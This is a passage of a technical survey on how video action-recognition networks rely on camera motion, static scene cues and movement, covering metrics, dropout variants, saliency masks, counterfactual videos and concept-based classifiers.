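Removing camera motion also limits which clips researchers can use. Wei and colleagues started with about 266,000 Kinetics videos and had about 58,000 left after automatically removing black bars and camera motion. The clips they kept probably have simpler camera movement than the discarded ones.

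Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page already offers both the original dataset and a stabilised version with the same clips and labels. Each stabilised clip comes with a mask file. Researchers could train a two-stream model on the original clips and test it on both versions to see how much it relies on camera motion. Retraining it on stabilised clips would instead show how well it can do without camera motion.

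#### An added pan

Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, tested six networks on videos with added camera disturbances. They tilted all the frames by the same angle, rotated each frame by a different random angle, or cropped each frame at a random position to imitate a shaking camera. They did not include steady pans, and they describe no flow input for any of the networks.

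Across these disturbances, SlowFast kept an average of 81 percent of its original accuracy on Kinetics-400 and 59 percent on Something-Something V2. The transformer TimeSformer kept 93 and 78 percent. The larger losses on Something-Something V2 don't necessarily indicate shortcuts, because a few of its labels name a camera movement.

The fixed tilt reduced accuracy more than the random rotation did, so movement doesn't explain all of the loss. Random shaking also isn't typical of any particular action, so a drop in accuracy when the picture shakes shows that a network is fragile, but not that it used a pan to predict "running".

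Tests with a camera in a new setting have similar problems. *Action Recognition* (2017) tested methods on videos from a moving robot. Three existing methods scored between 50 and 75 percent for squats and jumping rope, while the paper's own method, which trains on the region of the action instead of the whole frame, scored 100 and 93.75 percent. All these scores are multiples of 6.25, which suggests a very small test. The robot's videos may also differ from the training videos in more than camera motion.

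A program can easily add a steady pan to a short clip by sliding a 224-pixel window across a frame 320 pixels wide, which leaves room for 19 steps of five pixels. This is enough for the 2014 motion stream, which needs only 11 frames. The model should receive the flow without mean subtraction, which would cancel the added pan almost completely. The appearance stream would serve as a control, since it can respond only to the changed crop.

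#### Exchanged camera paths

A swap test, like those for actors and scenes, could show whether a model relies on camera motion. A program would stabilise a clip of a guitarist, then move the picture along the camera path from a clip of a runner. If the model now predicts "running", it is relying on camera motion. Swapping camera paths between two guitar clips would show how much the editing itself affects the predictions.

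Researchers can change the camera motion in real footage mainly when the camera turns in place. Moving the camera changes near and far objects differently and reveals surfaces the original camera didn't record. Rendered scenes avoid this problem. The MultiCamVideo dataset, for example, contains 136,000 videos of 13,600 computer-generated scenes, about ten per scene, with exact camera positions. Similar videos with action labels would let researchers change the camera's path while keeping the performance the same.

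### Recognising camera motion and relying on it

Recent work tests whether video language models can name a camera movement, not whether they use it to name an action. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called REVEAL in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. In its camera test, the model chooses among panning left or right, tilting up or down, and zooming in or out. Many of the clips show a computer-generated scene where only the camera moves, so the content gives no hint of the answer. Others come from cameras in moving cars.

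Half of the 12 models scored at or below chance, about 17 percent. A model that scores below chance may still have detected the camera's movement. When the camera pans right, the picture moves left, so a model that confuses the two directions would get every pan wrong.

Sethuraman and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find where the information was lost. They distinguish **encoding failures**, in which the information never reaches a model's features, from failures in which it does but is overridden by something else, such as a user's false claim about the video. They class camera motion as an encoding failure. For such failures, the classifiers stayed near chance at every stage, from the vision encoder to the last layers of the language model.

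Feng, Musunuri and Su (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, also found that video language models often misidentify camera movements. Their questions use one-second clips from MultiCamVideo and cover 15 basic movements, which can occur in combination. They tested Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder with a more flexible classifier, which could combine information across frames, and found weak traces of camera motion that faded in the deeper layers. The more flexible classifier may explain why they found weak traces rather than none.

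One method improved recognition of camera movement without retraining the language model. A separate network for 3D geometry supplies information about the camera, a small classifier turns it into labels such as "pan-left", and a program writes the labels for each second into the prompt. The language model can then describe the camera movement correctly, but this doesn't show whether it would use that movement to identify an action.

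A model may recognise every pan but ignore it when classifying the action. A model that can't name camera movements may still use them as a shortcut. The network that judged the direction of time was never trained to label tilts or zooms, but stabilising the clips lowered its score by 13 points.

A failure to encode camera motion is stronger evidence, since a model can't rely on information that its features don't contain. But a linear classifier's failure to tell six camera movements apart doesn't show that the features contain no information about camera motion. A pan also blurs the background and brings new parts of the scene into view, and a model could associate either effect with running without representing the direction of the pan. To test whether these models rely on camera motion, researchers would have to change only the camera's path and check whether the predicted action changes.

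## Measuring static and dynamic information inside the network

The linear classifiers that Sethuraman and colleagues trained on a model's features can only detect information labelled in advance, such as the direction of a camera pan. Kowal and colleagues use no such labels and instead compare a network's responses to two versions of the same video, one with either its movement or its original colours and textures removed.

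They measure these responses separately for each **unit**, or channel, which is one learned filter that responds at many positions in a clip. Averaging over those positions gives one number per unit and clip.

### From pairs of videos to shares

For action classifiers, the method has five steps:

1. Make static pairs. Both videos show the same clip in the same visual style, but with the frames in a different order.
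2. Make dynamic pairs. Both videos keep the frames in order, but a program repaints them in two different styles, which changes colour, brightness and texture.
3. Run a trained network on both videos of each pair and record every unit's response.
4. For each unit, calculate the correlation between its responses to the first and second videos, across all pairs of one kind.
5. Convert the correlations for a whole layer into shares.

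Suppose a unit's responses to a golf clip, a kitchen clip and a pool clip are 5, 1 and 3. If shuffling the frames leaves these responses unchanged, the static correlation is 1. If repainting the clips changes them to 2, 2 and 5, the dynamic correlation is 0. This unit depends on colour or texture, perhaps the green of the grass, and not on the order of the frames.

The share of a layer that the method assigns to a factor F, either static or dynamic, is

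share(F) = e^S(F) / ( e^S(static) + e^S(dynamic) + e^S(identical) )

S(F) is the correlation for that factor, averaged over the layer's units. The third kind of pair consists of two identical videos, so S(identical) is always 1. The printed formula sums the correlations instead of averaging them, which would make S(identical) equal the number of units. Kowal and colleagues state that it is 1 in every layer, so they must have used an average.

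With average correlations of 0.8 for static pairs and 0.3 for dynamic pairs, the three exponentials are 2.23, 1.35 and 2.72, which add up to 6.29. The shares are therefore about 35 percent static, 21 percent dynamic and 43 percent identical.

The fixed third term narrows the range of the static and dynamic shares, which must both lie between 15.5 and 42.2 percent as long as the correlations aren't negative. After training on Kinetics-400, a Slow network (the slow half of SlowFast, trained alone) had a static share of 38.4 percent and a dynamic share of 21.4 percent. This 17-point gap is almost two thirds of the possible range.

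Reversing the formula gives the average correlations behind the published shares. The table does this for the last layer of the Slow and Fast networks, each trained separately:

| Network and training data | Static share (percent) | Dynamic share (percent) | Static correlation | Dynamic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, Kinetics-400 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Slow, Diving48 | 34.0 | 23.1 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
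| Slow, Something-Something V2 | 32.6 | 23.6 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Fast, Kinetics-400 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Fast, Diving48 | 27.3 | 23.8 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Fast, Something-Something V2 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The static correlation of 0.95 in the top row means shuffling the frames hardly changes the Slow network's responses. On Something-Something V2, the correlation drops to 0.70, so the responses depend more on frame order. The dynamic correlation stays almost the same across the Slow network's three rows, so the differences between the rows' shares come almost entirely from the static pairs.

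Comparisons between datasets are less reliable than comparisons between networks, because the test videos differ too. Kowal and colleagues tested the networks trained on Kinetics-400 on repainted clips from ActivityNet, another action dataset, and tested the others on repainted clips from their own training dataset. Clips of dives look much alike, so a unit's response varies less from one clip to the next, and this alone can lower both correlations.

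The figures also changed between versions of the study. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* reports shares of 30.7 percent static and 28.2 percent dynamic for the Slow network on Something-Something V2. Those shares imply a dynamic correlation of 0.62 instead of 0.38.

### Sorting single units

A layer's average can't show whether some units specialise in one kind of information. Kowal and colleagues therefore also sort the units individually, according to whether each correlation is above 0.5:

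| Category | Static correlation | Dynamic correlation | What might behave this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | A detector of green grass |
| Dynamic | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | A detector of upward movement |
| Joint | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | A detector of guitar outlines |
| Residual | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Something sensitive to both edits |

By this count, the Slow network trained on Kinetics-400 has only static and joint units in its last layer. The layer formula gives that layer a dynamic share of 21.4 percent, so the share can't be the proportion of units that specialise in movement.

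The guitar detector in the table counts as joint even though it needs only a single frame, because shuffling and repainting the frames both preserve an object's outline. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that shape confounds the two factors, since perceiving an object's movement also reveals its boundary. A high dynamic correlation can therefore come from shapes alone.

Their results for the C2D network suggest that this happens in practice. C2D filters each frame separately and combines frames only by pooling, so it has little means of representing movement. Yet most of the single-stream 3D networks, including I3D and the Slow network, have about the same dynamic share as C2D. Kowal and colleagues conclude that these 3D networks don't capture sufficiently complex dynamics. The similarity also suggests that much of the dynamic share in all these networks may be information about shape.

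### Results for action classifiers

Kowal and colleagues applied the metrics to 3D networks, SlowFast and two video transformers, all trained on Kinetics-400. The single-stream networks were biased towards static information. Almost all of their units were static or joint, except in the Fast network, which also had dynamic units. In the transformers, the dynamic share rose until about halfway through the layers, then levelled off or fell slightly.

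Feichtenhofer and colleagues designed SlowFast so that the Slow stream would capture spatial content and the Fast stream would capture motion. The measurements partly confirm this division. The Fast stream has many dynamic units, more than a Fast network trained alone, and it also appears to pass dynamic information to the Slow stream. When the Slow stream takes four frames, the dynamic share of its last layer is 24.2 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for a Slow network trained alone. With eight frames, the gain is 3.3 points. The main text of the 2022 version reports that gain as early as the second of five stages, but the appendix reports it in the last layer.

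The pattern of specialised units doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold. When the researchers raised it as high as 0.8, the Fast network and SlowFast's Fast stream were still the only ones with dynamic units.

Training data also affects which units develop. Training on Something-Something V2 produced the most dynamic units in both the Slow and Fast networks, and training on Diving48 produced residual units. Kowal and colleagues take the residual units as a sign that something other than static and dynamic information matters for dives, but they don't identify it. The residual units could also result from the similarity of the diving clips, which lowers both correlations.

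In I3D and SlowFast, the balance between static and dynamic information settled during the first half of training.

### Segmentation models with a flow input

The researchers left out action classifiers that take optical flow because the field had largely moved away from them. They did measure three two-stream models for video object segmentation, the task of marking the pixels that belong to the main object in a video. Each model takes one RGB frame and one flow field. FusionSeg has no connections between its streams, MATNet passes features from the motion stream to the appearance stream, and RTNet passes them both ways.

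These models need different pairs because a single frame can't be shuffled. A static pair keeps the frame and randomly alters the directions and speeds in the flow, while a dynamic pair keeps the flow and repaints the frame.

Because FusionSeg has no cross connections between its streams, this design fixes some of its results in advance. The motion stream receives the same flow twice in a dynamic pair, so all its units must have a dynamic correlation of 1. Likewise, the appearance stream must have a static correlation of 1. The fusion layers, which combine features from both streams, are more informative.

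In all three models, the later fusion layers mostly encode more static than dynamic information. In FusionSeg, the static share rises from 25.9 percent in the early fusion layer to 30.1 percent in the last, while the dynamic share falls from 34.0 to 27.8 percent. However, altering the flow may leave the moving object's outline visible, so a unit that follows this outline could count as static even if it gets the outline from the motion stream.

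MATNet has the most dynamic units in its last fusion layer, while RTNet and FusionSeg have more joint ones. MATNet also did best at finding camouflaged animals, which are nearly invisible until they move. The average overlap between the marked region and the animal was 64.2 percent for MATNet, 60.7 percent for RTNet and 42.3 percent for FusionSeg.

Differences in training data explain part of MATNet's lead. The researchers trained FusionSeg only on DAVIS, a small dataset. MATNet's overlap was 67.3 percent when they trained it on DAVIS and a larger dataset, but 54.7 percent when they used DAVIS alone. With the same training data, MATNet still beat FusionSeg by 12 points, about half its original lead.

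How a model combines its streams also matters. RTNet gives the two streams weights that add up to one, so it can't weight motion more without weighting appearance less. Kowal and colleagues replaced this scheme with an unconstrained gate like MATNet's and retrained the model. Its overlap on camouflaged animals rose by 9.9 points. Some of this gain may come from the retraining, but the unconstrained gate also did better in a similar comparison within MATNet.

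### Removing units and discouraging static ones

A network can encode a cue without using it. For example, a unit may respond strongly to golf courses while the final layer gives its response almost no weight. Kowal and colleagues tested whether static and dynamic units affect predictions by setting the responses of selected units to zero in trained networks.

In the last layer of a SlowFast model trained on Something-Something V2, removing the 70 percent of units with the most dynamic information lowered accuracy by 5 points more than removing the 70 percent with the most static information. Both removals lowered accuracy more than removing units at random. The predictions therefore depend on both kinds of unit, and somewhat more on the dynamic ones.

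In MATNet's fourth fusion layer, removing the 40 percent of units with the most static information reduced the overlap between predicted and true masks of camouflaged animals to zero. The task was chosen because it depends on movement, but marking an animal's pixels also requires information about its shape, which static units may provide. Setting so many units to zero also gives the later layers input unlike anything they received in training, which can disrupt them regardless of what those units encoded.

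**StaticDropout** intervenes during training instead. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units for a training step so that a network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. StaticDropout is more likely to switch off units with a high static correlation. It shuffles the frames of the training clips, calculates the static correlation S_i of each unit i in the last layer before the classifier, and chooses units with probabilities

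p_i = e^S_i / Σ e^S_k

The sum runs over all units in the layer, and the dropout rate r determines how many to switch off. A unit with a correlation of 0.9 is only about twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.2, because e^0.7 is about 2. The method updates the correlations every 30 training steps and ends with a short phase of training without dropout.

The researchers tested it on a 50-layer Slow network with Something-Something V2 and with Something-Else, a version of the same data in which the objects that appear with an action in training never appear with it in the test set. The table gives accuracy and the share of dynamic units in the last layer, in percent:

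| Training method | Accuracy, Something-Something V2 | Accuracy, Something-Else | Dynamic units, Something-Something V2 | Dynamic units, Something-Else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 54.18 | 49.43 | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary dropout | 54.55 | 49.79 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| StaticDropout, r = 0.1 | 55.19 | 50.38 | 56.9 | 34.2 |
| StaticDropout, r = 0.3 | 54.55 | 51.16 | 53.6 | 45.1 |
| StaticDropout, r = 0.5 | 54.01 | 50.06 | 80.0 | 51.4 |

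StaticDropout greatly increased the share of dynamic units. It also reduced the networks' accuracy on shuffled clips relative to normal ones, so it changed their predictions as well as the metric. But shuffled clips are not an independent test of StaticDropout, because it uses them to decide which units to switch off, which gives it an advantage. ALBAR had a similar advantage on frozen clips.

Something-Else is a better test of whether a network relies less on objects. At r = 0.3, StaticDropout gained 1.4 points over ordinary dropout on Something-Else and nothing on Something-Something V2. This would be expected if the network had stopped using some links between objects and actions, but the gain is small and could be due to chance. On average, the gain came from rare classes, while accuracy on the most common classes fell slightly.

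Accuracy did not keep rising with the number of dynamic units. On Something-Something V2, the network with 80.0 percent dynamic units did slightly worse than the one with 10.7 percent. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a network should learn a balance of static and dynamic information. Some static units carry relevant cues, such as a golfer's posture, and StaticDropout switches these off as readily as units that respond to the grass.

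### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Correlations don't reveal which object or movement a unit detects. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, tried to make this visible in a two-stream network that takes RGB and optical flow. Starting from random noise in both inputs, a program repeatedly adjusts the colours and flow vectors to strengthen one unit's response, without changing the network. In simplified form, it looks for the input x that maximises

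a(x) − (penalty for extreme values) − κ · (changes across space)² − χ · (changes over time)²

where a(x) is the unit's response. The penalties keep the result from turning into meaningless high-frequency patterns. A large χ produces slow movement, and χ = 0 allows any speed.

One unit in the layer that joins the streams produced coloured blobs in the RGB input and moving round objects in the flow, which would suit "billiards". Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues later checked which test clips activated such a unit most (*Deep Insights into Convolutional Networks for Video Recognition*, 2019). Billiards came first, but table tennis and soccer juggling also ranked high, so the unit wasn't specific to one action.

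The pictures also depend on the penalties. For a unit that seems to detect playing the tabla, a pair of hand drums, strong smoothing produced a skin-coloured blob moving sideways, which the researchers interpret as the drummer's head. With no penalty on changes over time, the picture showed rapid movement where the hands would strike. Head movement could be a spurious cue for drumming, while the strikes are the action itself. The pictures don't show which the network uses in real clips.

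The clearest suspected shortcut concerns two UCF101 classes, "apply eye makeup" and "apply lipstick". The classes look very similar, yet the network recognised both with over 90 percent accuracy. The input that most strongly activated the lipstick output contained moving eyes. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues suggest that the network separates the classes partly by whether the eyes move, because eyes tend to stay still in the eye makeup clips.

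If so, this would be a dynamic shortcut in a network with a motion stream. A metric that counts dynamic units would give it the same credit as a response to the lipstick's movement. People hold their eyes still while someone applies makeup to them, so the cue isn't entirely accidental, but eye movement is not part of applying lipstick. Testing the explanation would require editing the lipstick clips so that the eyes stay still and checking whether the prediction changes.

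The 2019 study also examined a network in which a motion stream feeds into an appearance stream at several layers. Units just after a connection responded to clear patterns of movement, while units several layers later, just before the next connection, responded mostly to appearance. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues describe this as the appearance stream "forgetting" motion between connections. A measurement at one layer may therefore miss information that is present a few layers earlier. Many units in the middle layers had no obvious interpretation.

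### Concepts in video transformers

Information in a network is often spread over many units, so examining them one at a time can miss it. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) look for patterns across groups of units without deciding in advance whether the patterns should be static or dynamic. At each layer, their method divides a video into regions of similar features, which can span several frames. It then groups similar regions from 30 videos into a **concept**, such as "hand holding an object". People name the concepts afterwards by looking at the regions.

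The method measures how much a concept matters by hiding its regions from the network. Hiding a single concept has little effect because transformers tend to hold the same information in several places. The method therefore hides thousands of random sets of concepts and scores each concept by the average drop in performance over the sets that include it.

This method was applied to VideoMAE, a video transformer trained on Something-Something V2. For the class "dropping something into something", the most important concept followed the object until its release, then covered both the object and the container. The second most important covered only the container, and the third was a fixed region of the picture. The first concept appears to follow the action. The other two contain mostly static information, but the container is relevant to a label that includes "into something", so the importance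 of the second concept isn't evidence of a shortcut.

The importance scores also identified unnecessary parts of the network. For six classes that involve spilling, removing the least important third of the attention heads (parallel parts of each transformer layer) raised accuracy from 37.1 to 41.4 percent. With half removed, accuracy was still 37.8 percent. Some of what a network encodes can evidently be useless or even harmful for recognizing a particular set of actions.

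Kowal, Dave and colleagues also compared four video transformers trained in different ways and found 40 concepts that all four shared. The regions for these concepts overlapped by 17.1 percent on average, compared with 0.6 percent for all possible combinations. Much of that difference comes from the selection, which kept only concepts that overlapped by more than 15 percent. In the examples they examined, early layers encoded position, middle layers tracked objects and hands, and later layers responded to events such as an object falling into a container.

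The method favours compact, connected regions, and the researchers acknowledge that it has difficulty with concepts that aren't confined to one place. A camera pan moves the whole picture, so the method could easily miss a network's reliance on panning.

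## Explaining single predictions by place and time

To explain why a network labelled a particular clip "golf swing", researchers usually compute a **saliency map**, a heat map that scores each pixel of each frame by how much it contributed to the prediction. Correlations across many clips don't explain single predictions, because they describe how a unit usually behaves.

A classifier that recognises the golf club's shape could produce a map that highlights the club in every frame, and so could one that follows the swing. Some methods hide parts of the clip and record how far the class score falls, but hiding the club removes both its shape and its movement. Others trace the score back through the network's layers to the pixels. If the network's filters span several frames, a pixel can raise the score through its colour, its difference from the next frame, or both, and the map combines these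 effects into one number for that pixel.

### Early attempts to isolate movement

In *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions for Explainable Activity Recognition*, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the relevance of movement by subtraction. They computed a relevance map for a clip, then one for each still clip made by repeating a single frame. Relevance in a still clip can come only from appearance, so they subtracted it and attributed the rest to movement. In a clip of pull-ups, this left mainly the man's head and body. But the network no longer recognised pull-ups in the still clips, and labelled four of them "wall push-ups", "golf swing" and, twice, "clean and jerk". The researchers called their method an approximation.

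A year later, Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, objected that such still clips are unlike anything the network saw in training. Their method kept only the areas where relevance changed sharply between frames. With two common kinds of saliency map, about 90 percent of the relevance was fairly stable over time, which they took as a sign that their 3D network relied mostly on context. However, relevance also changes when a cue visible in a single frame moves across the picture. For example, a guitar that the network detects by its shape could pass this filter if someone carries it past the camera.

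The explanation also depends on the saliency method. In the 2020 study, fine-grained maps from two methods overlapped on only 2.8 percent of the relevant area.

In *Interpreting video features*, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020) searched for a short stretch of frames that lowered the class score as much as possible when frozen or reversed. They also used a saliency map to show which parts of the picture the prediction depended on, but they computed it independently of the search over frames.

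### One mask for pixels and one for frames

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, learn a pixel mask and a frame mask together for already trained classifiers. Their main tests use two sets of first-person kitchen videos, EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+, where the classifier names a verb and a noun, such as "put down" and "plate". The pixel mask should mark the pixels that support the noun, and the frame mask should mark the frames that support the verb.

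The pixel mask M_a has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel in the clip's eight frames. It blends the original clip x with a heavily blurred copy:

x_a = M_a · x + (1 − M_a) · (blurred x)

The frame mask M_m has one value per frame. Frames with a value above 0.5 stay, and each of the rest becomes a copy of the nearest frame that stays. In a clip of someone pouring water, the mask kept frames 3 and 6, counting from 0. The classifier therefore received frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6 and 6, or two still pictures with one jump between them.

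For each clip, the program adjusts both masks over 500 steps, which takes about 12 seconds, to minimise

L = − log p(noun) − log p(verb) + λ_A · A_a + λ_M · A_m + λ_S · K + λ_D · mean( M_a · (1 − M_m) )

The first two terms are low when the classifier still gives its original noun and verb high probabilities. A_a and A_m penalise only masks that exceed a set budget. K favours connected regions over scattered pixels. The last term penalises marked pixels in frozen frames, because the classifier never receives those pixels.

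For Something-Something V2, which has one label per clip, the probability of that label replaces the first two terms. An extra term pushes the frame mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow.

### How well the masks capture the evidence

The **deletion score** is the classifier's average confidence while a program removes the marked evidence step by step, starting with the highest mask values. The program blurs pixels to test the pixel mask and freezes frames to test the frame mask. A low score means confidence fell quickly.

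There are also two fidelity scores. **Fidelity+** is the share of clips that keep their original prediction when the classifier receives only the marked evidence. **Fidelity−** is the share whose prediction changes when the classifier receives everything except that evidence.

The table gives results for TSM, an image network that exchanges some features between neighbouring frames. In each cell, the first number is for the factored masks and the second is for STEP, an earlier method that learns a single mask. Vasu and colleagues added a frame mask to STEP for this comparison.

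| Measure | EGTEA Gaze+ | EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, pixels (lower is better) | 0.27 / 0.46 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Deletion score, frames (lower is better) | 0.25 / 0.79 | 0.21 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.44 |
| Fidelity+, pixels | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Fidelity+, frames | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.65 | 0.13 / 0.93 |
| Fidelity−, pixels | 0.25 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.87 | 0.60 / 0.66 |
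| Fidelity−, frames | 0.82 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.61 |
| Pixels kept (percent) | 12.4 / 60.6 | 10.3 / 70.2 | 22.8 / 79.3 |
| Frames kept (percent) | 37.9 / 81.8 | 24.5 / 89.8 | 22.1 / 86.7 |

The frame mask works well on the kitchen videos. It keeps two or three of the eight frames. Those frames alone are nearly always enough to preserve the prediction, and removing them usually changes it.

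The pixel mask is less convincing, because removing the marked pixels changed the prediction in only 25 percent of the EGTEA Gaze+ clips and 44 percent of the EPIC-Kitchens-55 clips. The remaining pixels were often enough for the classifier to make the same prediction. STEP has a higher Fidelity− for pixels on all three datasets, although the paper's conclusion claims that its own method scores highest for both masks. But STEP removes far more of the picture, which makes it easier to change a prediction.

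On Something-Something V2, the frame mask has an excellent deletion score, but the frames it keeps preserve the prediction in only 13 percent of clips, so it has evidently missed much of the evidence. In a separate test on 50 clips, the figure was 46.5 percent, but the mask kept 67.1 percent of the frames. Vasu and colleagues warn that a low deletion score does not by itself show that an explanation is good. When they made the last term of the objective very weak, the deletion score on this dataset fell almost to zero because the frame mask had collapsed.

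### Appearance and movement still mix

The noun and verb probabilities each depend on both masks, so the objective doesn't assign the noun to one mask and the verb to the other. Vasu and colleagues measured how strongly each term pushed on each mask at the end of the search. In the median clip, the verb term pushed on the pixel mask 0.85 times as strongly as the noun term did, and the noun term pushed on the frame mask 1.23 times as strongly as the verb term did. If the noun term pushed only on the pixel mask and the verb term only on the frame mask, both ratios would be 0.

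The researchers acknowledge that these gradients don't separate cleanly. Giving the noun and verb separate terms helps only modestly. Merging them into one raised the deletion score for frames from 0.234 to 0.285 on 50 clips, and the score for pixels from 0.128 to 0.152.

Blurring and freezing don't cleanly separate appearance from movement. Blurring a hand hides both its posture and the fine movements of its fingers. Freezing removes movement, but also anything visible only in the discarded frames. If a plate is visible in just one frame, the frame mask may keep that frame because of how the plate looks.

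Freezing a frame also stops both the actor and the camera, which matters especially in first-person video. In the clip of someone pouring water, the mask discarded a frame in which the camera turns away. If a mask keeps frames in which a hand lowers a plate while the camera tilts down, it can't show which movement the classifier used. Stabilising the clip first could help separate them.

### The "wash" example

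The frame mask can still help find suspicious classes. Vasu and colleagues grouped 200 clips from EGTEA Gaze+ by predicted verb and looked for verbs with few kept frames and high confidence. "Wash" ranked first, with an average of 0.8 of 8 frames kept and about 90 percent confidence. "Cut" was second, with 1.4 frames and 85 percent.

Washing is a movement, but the researchers suspect that the classifier recognises it mostly from static cues such as the sink or running water. To test this, they suggest freezing the clip at its most informative frame. The classifier's confidence should stay high if it relies on a static shortcut for "wash", and should fall for a verb that it recognises by movement. The opposite test would keep the appearance and change the movement.

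The evidence so far is limited. The average for "wash" comes from only five clips, which kept four frames in total, so at least one clip kept none. Under the published formula, each frame in such a clip copies another frame, chosen by closeness and mask value. If the mask values are about equal, as they are when the search starts, each frame copies a neighbour and the clip still moves. A count of zero kept frames therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier received a still picture.

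Even if one frame is enough for the prediction, that frame may show a relevant cue, such as two hands rubbing a plate under a tap. Replacing the background would help show whether the classifier relies on the hands or just the sink.

### Videos that change the prediction

A **counterfactual explanation** shows what would have to be different for the classifier to predict another label. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, generate such explanations as videos with a method called BTTF. It uses Wan-I2V, a generative model that turns a picture and random noise into a video beginning with that picture. With the picture fixed, different noise gives a different continuation, so the program can search for a suitable video by adjusting the noise:

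1. It finds noise that approximately reproduces the original video, so that the search starts nearby.
2. It adjusts this noise until the classifier predicts the chosen label. An additional penalty keeps the colour statistics similar to the original but allows people and objects to move.

The text prompt doesn't include the chosen label, such as "kick", so the generator can't simply produce a kick based on its own training. Only the classifier's response guides the video towards that label.

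Wang and colleagues applied BTTF to a Video Swin transformer trained on NTU RGB+D, a dataset with 60 action classes. The videos generated for "kicking" consistently showed someone stepping backwards, with no kick. In the training data, the researchers found many "kicking" clips in which one person kicks and another moves back to dodge. They concluded that the classifier had mistaken the dodge for the kick.

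This spurious cue, the step back, is itself a movement, so a motion stream would receive it along with the kick. Freezing the frames would probably remove it, and a frame mask could correctly mark it as important, but a researcher who took "motion" to mean "kick" would miss the shortcut.

The training clips make the explanation plausible, but the finding depends on generated videos. A more direct test would give the classifier real clips of a person stepping back with nobody kicking, and of a person kicking with nobody dodging. The classifier was also only 54.2 percent accurate. The researchers had trained it to resist **adversarial changes**, which are small patterns of noise that alter a prediction without changing what a person sees, so an ordinarily trained classifier might have learned something else.

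A counterfactual video can include changes that are unnecessary for the new prediction. When the researchers turned a salute into "cheer" without the first stage of the search, the person stepped to the right before raising both arms. With the first stage, the person raised both arms without stepping, and the classifier's confidence was the same, at 98 percent, so the step was irrelevant to the prediction.

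BTTF is also better suited to finding shortcuts based on motion than those based on place or clothing, because every generated video starts from the original first frame and mostly keeps the same setting and clothes. It can reveal that a classifier counts stepping back as kicking, but it is unlikely to change the setting from, for example, a kitchen to a golf course. A four-second video takes about two hours to generate on a high-end graphics processor, and the generator needs additional training on similar videos.

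Researchers don't yet have a good way to score such videos. On a classifier of facial expressions, BTTF produced the chosen label in 99 percent of cases. An ordinary adversarial attack did so in 100 percent and stayed much closer to the original video by the usual measures, but its changes were meaningless noise.

### Building the separation into the model

Masks and counterfactual videos explain an existing classifier. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead build a classifier, DANCE, that must base its predictions on named concepts. Unlike concept discovery in transformers, DANCE fixes its concepts before training the layers that use them.

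DANCE starts with VideoMAE, which turns the clip into a list of numbers and receives no further training. A concept layer converts this list into scores for three kinds of concept:

- **Motion concepts** are groups of similar pose sequences. A program tracks people's joints in short parts of the training videos and groups the sequences automatically.
- **Object concepts** are words such as "baseball bat". GPT-4o lists objects that often appear with each action, and a model that compares videos with text estimates how well each word fits each training video.
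- **Scene concepts** are places such as "tennis court", obtained in the same way.

A final linear layer predicts the action from these scores alone. Each concept adds its score times its weight for a class to that class's total. For example, if "table tennis club" has a score of 2 and a weight of 0.4 for "table tennis shot", it adds 0.8 to that class's total.

The table compares DANCE with a classifier that uses the same VideoMAE network but no concepts. HAA-100 is a dataset of human actions, and Penn Action consists mostly of sports. Accuracies are in percent:

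| Dataset | Without concepts | DANCE |
|---|---|---|
| KTH | 89.7 | 91.1 |
| Penn Action | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| HAA-100 | 73.5 | 70.7 |
| UCF101 | 88.4 | 87.5 |

Using the concepts therefore lowers accuracy only slightly. Lee and colleagues also ran a user study that compared DANCE with three other methods. In each comparison, more than 70 percent of responses favoured DANCE for understanding a prediction. Participants rated how well its motion concepts matched the movements in videos at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for motion concepts written by GPT-4o. Participants found the explanations clear, but a clear explanation can still be wrong about what the network used.

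When the researchers reversed a clip of someone bowing, DANCE's prediction changed to "burpee" and the main motion concepts showed someone standing up. In another clip, DANCE mistook a cricket shot for a table tennis shot, largely because of the scene concept "table tennis club". Switching that concept off corrected the prediction. These individual examples don't show how often such corrections work.

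The researchers also edited the final layer and tested it on the UCF101 version of SCUBA, which replaces the backgrounds. For "volleyball spiking", a relevant motion concept responded to the clips but had a weight of zero. Raising the weight to 1 corrected 98 predictions and caused one new error. Changing the weights for golf and tennis swings also helped, and overall accuracy rose from 77.7 to 82.0 percent. The volleyball concept can evidently respond without the whole original court, though parts of the court may remain in these clips.

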